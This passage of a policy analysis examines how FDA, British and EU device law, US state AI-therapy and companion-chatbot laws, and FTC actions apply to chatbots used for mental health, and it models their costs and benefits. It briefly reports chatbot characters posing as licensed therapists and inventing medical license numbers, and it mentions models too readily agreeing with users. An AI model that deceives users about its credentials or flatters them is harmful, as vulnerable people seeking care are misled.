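The FDA has not authorized any generative AI product for a mental health condition. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker published by an app company, found none in the agency's list of 1,614 authorizations of AI-enabled devices as of late September 2026. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports more broadly that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. There appears to be no public case of the FDA acting against a general assistant because people use it as therapy.

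The FDA does clear older kinds of mental health software. In July 2026, it cleared Motivista, a prescription app that patients use alongside a clinician's care to treat some symptoms of schizophrenia. Moen counts four such clearances in psychiatry since 2024, none of them for generative AI. The FDA also lists guidance on evidence for digital mental health treatments among its planned documents, but gives no publication date.

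On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices generally. It proposes judging risk by how far the software directs or takes an action and by what happens if its output is wrong. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that this doesn't help a company tell whether its product is a device. The FDA acknowledges in the paper that some or all of the generative AI functions now spreading through health care may fall outside its focus, but it doesn't say which.

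The paper doesn't change any rules. The FDA calls it a basis for discussion on its web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and leaves open whether the ideas would require new legal powers. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, since the FDA's earlier work on AI devices began with a similar paper in 2019 and took years to produce its main guidance.

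Patients, health care providers and companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments on its framework for generative AI medical devices, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). One came from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include developers of AI models. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the proposed way of judging risk but asks the FDA not to call tools "devices" if they fall outside the statutory definition.

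### Britain

British law also relies on the maker's intended purpose, as shown by the label, instructions and promotional material. In February 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on applying this to digital mental health technology. Whether a product counts as a device depends mainly on whether it has a medical purpose, such as treating a mental health condition, and whether its software does enough to qualify. Software that works out a course of treatment from a patient's answers clearly does enough, but an electronic leaflet about depression does not.

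A chatbot built on a language model would easily have enough functionality to be a medical device, so its status would depend on its purpose. In a 2023 blog post, an MHRA official wrote that general-purpose language models are unlikely to be medical devices if their developers make no medical claims. Models that a developer adapts or directs toward medical purposes probably are devices. So in the earlier example, the assistant would fall outside British device law, the stress-management aid probably would too, and the depression treatment would be a device.

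A maker that claims its software treats depression may face lighter regulation in Britain than in the United States. Under current British rules, much therapy software belongs to Class I, the lowest risk class. The maker of a Class I device needs clinical evidence, but it declares its own compliance and then registers the product with the MHRA. Software that helps with diagnosis tends to face an outside review. For example, Limbic Access, a chatbot that helps NHS services assess new patients, obtained Class IIa certification in 2023. The government plans to move more software into the higher classes, which would bring British rules closer to the European Union's.

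### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 26, 2021, is even more explicit about general products. According to its introductory text, general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when people use it in a health care setting, and neither is software intended for lifestyle and well-being. The first two versions of the example chatbot would therefore be outside the regulation.

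The third would be a device, and its class would depend largely on Rule 11, the regulation's main rule for software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, which requires a review by an independent body. The class rises if a bad decision could cause serious harm or death. Official guidance on the rule also gives the example of software that assesses a patient's depression and adapts the therapy by itself, which is close to a fully automated therapist. Such software can fall into Class III, the highest, under a separate rule for devices that both diagnose and treat.

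An AI product that is a medical device also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, if device law requires an outside review. Its maker then has further duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The risk management must cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so foreseeable use matters, but only once a product has qualified as high-risk because of its intended purpose.

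| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on some AI practices, such as harmful manipulation and exploiting people's vulnerabilities |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models |
| August 2, 2026 | Chatbots must make clear to people that they are talking to AI |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in medical devices |

The last date was originally August 2, 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone it by a year. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed loosening Rule 11 and exempting medical devices from most of the AI Act's direct high-risk duties, so the combined burden on therapy chatbots may shrink.

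The other duties in the table can apply to a general assistant whatever its maker claims. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include foreseeable harm to public health. But EU law doesn't require the maker of a general assistant to test whether people with depression who rely on it get better or worse.

### Who pays for making a claim

These rules mainly burden companies that claim a benefit and try to prove it. A company can have far more users in distress and not have to give the device regulator any evidence, as long as it makes no such claim. Publishing research can also be risky for a general assistant's maker, because advertising a good trial that found the assistant eased depression would give the FDA evidence of a medical purpose.

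Woebot Health launched Woebot, a scripted chatbot, in 2017. In 2021, the FDA granted a version for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but isn't an authorization. The company closed the app on June 30, 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She also said the agency had not worked out how to regulate language models, which the company wanted to use.

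That account is plausible, but it comes from the company itself. The FDA didn't order Woebot to close, and the app had been available for years without authorization as a treatment. By 2025 it was also competing with ChatGPT, which was free and could talk about anything. A scripted app might have lost its users under any rules. The closure is weaker evidence that the rules put Woebot out of business than that they made it harder for the app to become an authorized treatment.

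Still, it is odd that Woebot's maker sought authorization and left the market while general assistants, with no authorization to seek, kept growing. Some of Woebot's users presumably moved to ChatGPT, which converses more flexibly but has had less mental health testing.

A company that makes a medical claim and wins FDA authorization could earn money from insurers. Bradley Karlin of the federal research agency ARPA-H said at the FDA's meeting that payers tend to favor prescription software that the FDA has cleared and don't yet cover standalone chatbots. But if the trials and application cost $40 million and have an even chance of success, authorization must be worth at least $80 million for the company to break even on average.

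The FDA is trying to reduce the cost for some products. Its TEMPO pilot exempts selected devices from certain requirements while their makers collect data on real patients through Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people (Reuter, 2026, *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*). Depression and anxiety are among the four areas the pilot covers. In July the FDA (2026) announced the first participant, but it was Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors. Devices in the pilot must be part of clinician-supervised outpatient treatment, so the pilot would not help the uninsured line cook, who has no clinician.

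### Should actual use decide instead?

Refoua and colleagues want governments to write rules that explicitly cover general assistants used for emotional support. They argue that these products operate at the largest scale with the least oversight. Another speaker at the FDA's meeting, Sneha Dave of the patient group Generation Patient, urged the agency to regulate AI companions as medical devices because people often use them for mental health support.

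There is a good case for considering how people use a general assistant when deciding whether it is a medical device. Its label stays the same when a person moves from asking about spreadsheets to asking about despair, as many of the users that Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had done. The maker often has better information about this use than anyone else, and can see from its own data whether a change to the model makes people rely on it more. An outside regulator could not learn this from the advertising alone.

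In 1996, the FDA used a similar argument to claim authority over cigarettes, although their makers did not sell them as drugs. It argued that the effects of nicotine were foreseeable, that most smokers used cigarettes to get those effects, and that the companies knew it. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), mainly because Congress had passed separate laws on tobacco. So the decision didn't settle whether foreseeable use can make an ordinary product a device.

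The main objection is that a test based on foreseeable use would make every general assistant a device. Some people will foreseeably tell a chatbot about their depression. They will also search the web for advice, watch videos about it and write in a diary, so a rule broad enough to cover ChatGPT could easily cover a search engine.

A test based on actual use would need a threshold, and both of the obvious ones give strange results. Suppose a small app has 50,000 users, 90% of whom use it as therapy, and a general assistant has 800 million users, 1% of whom do. A test based on a product's main use would make the app a device, with its 45,000 therapy users, but not the assistant, with its 8 million. A test based on the number of therapy users would make the assistant a device even though 99% of its users never use it as therapy. The assistant's maker could also change its status by changing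 whether it counts conversations about feelings as therapy, and the surveys and usage logs described earlier differ widely on such counts.

Device status would also be a poor fit for a product with so many uses. The FDA reviews a device for particular conditions and patients, and it may need to review significant changes unless it has approved a plan for them in advance. A general assistant might receive several updates a year, mostly to improve skills such as coding. Its maker could run trials for depression, anxiety and every other problem users mention, or it could stop the assistant from discussing mental health. Stopping those conversations would be much cheaper, but it would leave the line cook without any support.

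A narrower rule could focus on what a maker builds instead of what users type. The FDA already assesses software function by function, so it could treat a "therapy mode" as a device without regulating the same company's coding tools. A maker that designed its assistant to track a user's depression score, plan a course of sessions and offer treatment exercises would struggle to argue that it had no medical purpose. This rule would stop companies from avoiding device law by leaving one word out of their advertising. But it wouldn't cover ordinary conversations in which a user asks for help and the assistant gives it, and most of this use seems to happen that way.

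For those conversations, lawmakers could impose safety duties on large general assistants without calling them devices. Refoua and colleagues propose independent audits of how readily a model agrees with users and how consistently it detects a crisis as a conversation gets longer. They also want companies to share anonymized harm data with researchers and health authorities. Vecchione and colleagues would go beyond crisis replies and hold companies accountable for the design choices and commercial incentives that encourage people to rely on a chatbot.

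These duties seem a better fit than device status, because a company can test how its assistant responds to suicidal users without proving that it cures depression. They could depend on the number of users, so a small developer wouldn't need the same staff as OpenAI. But they would do little to show whether anyone benefits. A maker that wanted to advertise a benefit would still have to comply with device law, and public funders could pay for independent trials where makers have no reason to run their own.

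Requiring makers of general assistants to report harm would be a sensible place to start. The maker of an authorized depression app must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA if the app may have caused or contributed to them. The maker of a general assistant has no such duty under device law, even if it learns that a user attempted suicide after months of conversations. These reports would let regulators see whether the same fault keeps turning up, though they wouldn't show how often chatbots cause harm, for the reasons given earlier.

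## What do laws on AI therapy forbid, and what would they do to people with no other care?

American state laws on AI therapy mostly forbid companies from offering or advertising a chatbot as a therapist. They rarely cover general assistants, so people without insurance can probably still talk to ChatGPT in every state, though in some states they can no longer get a chatbot designed for therapy. Laws on companion chatbots may matter more to them, because those laws require companies to respond when a user mentions suicide.

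Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counted eighteen such laws in sixteen states by late October 2026. None was in force in April 2025, and there is still no federal statute. The state laws apply whether or not a product is a medical device.

### The Illinois act

Illinois wrote the model for the strictest laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. After a hearing, the state's licensing department can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the circumstances and the harm done. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation. A company that ran one advertisement and had 5,000 Illinois users might owe up to $10,000 if the advertisement is the violation, or up to $50 million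 if each user counts as one.

The act defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health. A broad reading would cover ChatGPT calming a student before an exam, but also a yoga teacher who promises less stress. The act exempts self-help materials that are open to the public and don't purport to offer therapy, and the maker of a general assistant would rely on that exemption. A regulator might reply that a live conversation isn't "material". The maker probably has the better argument, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

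Licensed therapists face tighter limits. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but they need the client's written consent if this involves recording or transcribing sessions. They must not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients or "detect emotions or mental states".

Those limits would rule out some of the safeguards that made chatbots safer in trials. An Illinois therapist who set up a service like Kai, in which clinicians reviewed messages flagged by software, would seem to break the act in two ways: by letting AI counsel clients and by letting software judge their state of mind. The act has no exception for chatbots that have done well in a trial or have clinicians on call.

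### Nevada, Utah and the laws of 2026

Nevada's law, in force since July 2025, covers AI companies, clinicians and schools. A company may not state or imply that its system is a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist or doctor. It also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. The penalty is up to $15,000 per violation. General assistants are not specifically programmed for therapy, but if one told a user it was a therapist, the state could try to treat that reply as the company's own claim.

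Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates them. According to Moen, a chatbot must disclose that it is not human before the first use, after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks. Companies may not sell what users type or use it to target advertisements. Quartz (2026) reports fines of up to $2,500 per violation and court penalties of up to $5,000. A company that files a detailed safety policy with the state gains a defense against claims that it practiced therapy without a license.

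Utah's definition could reach general assistants more easily than the others. It covers chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the company claims *or a reasonable person would believe* that they can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. Millions of people already use ChatGPT that way, which suggests that a reasonable person could believe it can help. OpenAI could argue that a reasonable person would read the terms of use, but many reasonable people probably don't.

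Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont passed laws in 2026. These mostly rest on the states' power to license mental health professionals, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Rhode Island copied the Illinois act almost word for word, and Vermont passed its own version the same month. Colorado's law took effect on August 12. State representative Gretchen Rydin, who supported it, argued that patients were mistaking chatbots for legitimate therapy (DHInsights, 2026). But a rule about who may provide therapy does little for patients who make that mistake with a product that wasn't sold as therapy.

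*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists these five states along with Illinois and Nevada. Tennessee belongs on that list only loosely, because its law does no more than forbid advertising or representing an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and consumers can sue.

California nearly joined them. SB 903 would have stopped companies from advertising psychotherapy delivered through companion chatbots. It passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. The bill was also looser than the Illinois act in one useful way. According to CalMatters, it would have let AI make therapeutic decisions or detect mental states if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the results.

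The lopsided votes fit public opinion. In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults, more people thought chatbots hurt those who use them for social and mental health support than thought they help (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*).

### Companion-chatbot laws

Moen counts twelve companion-chatbot laws in eleven states. The laws generally require a company to tell users they are talking to AI and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services, even if it doesn't sell the chatbot as therapy.

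New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025. It applies to systems designed to simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. ChatGPT remembers users and discusses their personal lives, but OpenAI could argue that it is mainly a work tool. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from companies that break the law.

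California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, has a wider definition. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, except those used *only* for purposes such as customer service or productivity. People also talk to general assistants about personal matters such as breakups, so the law probably covers them. Companies must have a protocol for suicidal users and give minors extra protection, including reminders to take breaks, as Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains. An injured user can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

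In September 2026, Newsom also signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the law allows a child who suffers actual harm to sue, or a parent to sue on the child's behalf.

| Law | Who must comply | Main rule | Does it cover a general assistant? | Maximum penalty |
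|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Anyone offering therapy | A licensed professional must conduct it | Probably not | $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | AI companies, clinicians, schools | No posing as a therapist, no AI built to practice therapy | Perhaps, if it claims to be a therapist | $15,000 per violation |
| Utah | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Disclose AI, don't sell users' data | Possibly | $2,500 per violation, or $5,000 in court |
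| Tennessee | Anyone advertising AI | No claim that it can act as a mental health professional | Only if someone advertises it that way | $5,000 per violation |
| New York | Operators of AI companions | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user | Unclear | $15,000 a day |
| California (SB 243) | Operators of companion chatbots | Crisis protocol, protections for minors | Probably | $1,000 per violation or actual losses |

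McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to get states to word their rules to exempt some key products. If a state exempts the products that most people confide in, even a strict crisis rule will protect few people.

### Consumer protection and federal law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue false claims under existing law. In 2025, it finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had sold an AI service as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot sold as an "AI therapist" without similar testing. In September 2025, the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Google's parent, to explain how they check the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Those orders did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing, and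 there appears to be no public FTC case against a general assistant over its use as therapy.

The states have been more active. Apart from the suits against OpenAI described earlier, they have focused mostly on Character.AI, whose users can talk to characters that pose as psychologists and therapists. Pennsylvania sued its maker in May 2026, partly because a character had given a false medical license number. The month after the suit, a reporter checked ten other popular companion and role-playing chatbots and found that characters on five sites, including Replika, also claimed to hold Pennsylvania medical licenses and made up numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*).

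Character.AI's maker has since entered bankruptcy, and it is unclear who will get its users' conversations. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked for privacy and safety protections in any sale of the business. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the company holds private chats about users' mental health and relationships.

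Federal law could still override, or pre-empt, the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers unlawful or too burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. WilmerHale reports that company executives met Trump in late September 2026 to endorse a federal approach that favors self-regulation.

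The therapy bans are probably harder to challenge than most state AI laws, because states have traditionally licensed professionals. Aldhalimi (2026) reviews state statutes and argues for a risk-based federal framework because differences between states leave users unevenly protected. For example, a user can find different chatbots available in Illinois and Indiana, although the danger to the user is the same.

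### What the laws have changed so far

The clearest effects are on therapy chatbots. After the Illinois act passed, Slingshot AI stopped offering its chatbot, Ash, in the state. Earkick kept offering the same kind of product but changed its description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Ash's former users in Illinois and Earkick's users could still use ChatGPT.

Newsday (2025) reported that app developers, policymakers and mental health advocates agreed that the patchwork of state laws was not enough to protect users or hold the makers of harmful products accountable. Illinois does not appear to have published any fine under its act. No study appears to have measured whether people in states with bans now see therapists more often, use general assistants more or go without help.

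### When would chatbots lower the average benefit?

A simple model can show what a law would have to achieve to help more than it hurts. Suppose that every user would otherwise have had either therapy or no care. Call the benefit of a chatbot over no care *B*, the benefit of therapy over no care *T*, and the share of users whom the chatbot diverts from therapy *s*. People who would have had no care gain *B*. People who would have seen a therapist get *B* instead of *T*, so they lose the difference. The average change is

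(1 − *s*) × *B* + *s* × (*B* − *T*) = *B* − *s* × *T*

Chatbots lower the average benefit only if *s* is greater than *B* ÷ *T*. ChatGPT's effect on depression in the small trial described earlier gives *B* = 0.44. With an illustrative *T* of 0.7, chatbots would leave users better off on average as long as they diverted less than about 63% of them from therapy (0.44 ÷ 0.7).

If 30 of every 100 users would otherwise have seen a therapist, those 30 lose 0.26 each and the other 70 gain 0.44 each, for an average gain of 0.23. The line cook is among the 70, and the teacher who canceled her therapist is among the 30. His gain doesn't make up for her loss, and a law that improves the average might still leave one of them worse off.

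The 63% is not an estimate of anything real, because it depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well.

| Assumption | *B* | *T* | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT trial and illustrative therapy | 0.44 | 0.70 | 63% |
| Placebo effect of 0.28 removed from the chatbot only | 0.16 | 0.70 | 23% |
| Placebo effect removed from both | 0.16 | 0.42 | 38% |
| Diverted users would have done very well in therapy | 0.44 | 1.20 | 37% |
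| Chatbot has almost no effect, as in pooled trials for anxiety | 0.03 | 0.70 | 4% |

Ueda found that 22.7% of weekly users see professionals less often than before they used AI. This figure isn't *s*, because it includes people who would have cut back anyway and misses those who never booked a first appointment. If it were, the conclusion would depend on how one treats the placebo effect, since 22.7% is far below 63% but almost exactly 23%.

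The inputs also come from trials with different patients and lengths of treatment. All of them report effects in standard deviations, but a standard deviation can represent a different number of PHQ-9 points in each trial, so dividing one effect by another may compare different units. The model also leaves out people who use a chatbot alongside therapy, who may do better or worse than with therapy alone.

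Rare, severe harm barely affects the result. If a chatbot caused one death per 10,000 users, and each death counted as a loss of 100 units (more than 200 times the benefit to a typical user), the average would fall by 0.01 and the break-even share would go from 63% to 61%. Among 10 million users, that rate would mean 1,000 deaths. A regulator who looked only at the average could miss these deaths, which are arguably the best reason to regulate.

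### Comparing the options

A ban that really stopped people from using chatbots for support would leave the 100 imaginary users worse off by an average of 0.23, because the 70 with no other care would be left with none. California's governor made a similar objection in 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, a bill on minors' use of chatbots. Newsday (2025) reports that he said it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. According to Tech Policy Press, the bill would have kept companion chatbots from children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. No current language model could reliably meet that test.

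The Illinois act bans much less than that, which limits both the harm and the good it can do. If everyone who used a banned therapy chatbot moved to ChatGPT, the modelled outcomes would barely change, since ChatGPT did about as well as ChatMind. But some users might lose human supervision, which matters most in emergencies too rare to show up in averages. States could avoid this by exempting chatbots that have passed independent trials and have clinicians on call.

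A law that bans only false claims, like Tennessee's, has a better balance of benefits and harms. It takes nothing away from the cook, and it might keep someone like the teacher from believing that a chatbot can replace her therapist. If it led 5 of the 30 diverted users to return to therapy, each would gain 0.26. The average gain across all 100 users would be only 0.013, but there would be hardly any loss to offset it. However, the makers of general assistants already avoid such claims, so the ban would change little about the products most people use.

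**Crisis-response duties** barely change the average outcome but address severe harm directly. They also apply regardless of what a company claims about its chatbot, at least where the law's definition covers general assistants. Like the threat of lawsuits, they could lead companies to end any conversation that mentions suicide, so a good rule would also require the chatbot to keep talking safely. Reminders that the user is talking to AI probably do less. In the Swedish feedback trial, what people were told about who wrote their comments made no detectable difference, which suggests that reminders neither harm nor help users much.

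Independent testing would help with the uncertainty about *B*, the model's biggest weakness. In 2026, California passed two laws that create a state-recognized framework for independent audits of AI, following Connecticut and Virginia. Such audits could check how an assistant handles suicidal users, but measuring *B* would require trials, probably publicly funded.

Referral requirements help only if there are providers to refer people to. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release supporting SB 903, acknowledges that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) also links the use of chatbots to an overburdened care system. If an assistant tells the cook to see a therapist, he still faces a price of $143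 a session. A referral to a clinic that charges by income might help him, so a useful rule would require assistants to keep accurate local listings with prices and waiting times.

**Public payment** is the only one of these options that could give the cook a therapist. At $1,719 for twelve sessions, $1 million buys about 580 courses of therapy. If those patients would otherwise have used a free chatbot, each course produces a gain of 0.26 in the model, or about 151 units in total. The same money would buy a $60 tested tool for about 16,700 people. The tool would match the therapy's total gain if it outperformed the free assistant by an average of only 0.009 per person.

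No realistic trial could detect a benefit that small, since it would need nearly 200,000 people per group. A health service that relied on this calculation could pay for an improvement that no patient would notice. It would do better to require a tool to show a meaningful advantage over free assistants before paying for it. Until one does, the money would probably do more good if spent on human care for the people chatbots serve worst, such as those with suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. The 0.26 is probably far too low for them, because they are the most likely to need someone who can act in an emergency.
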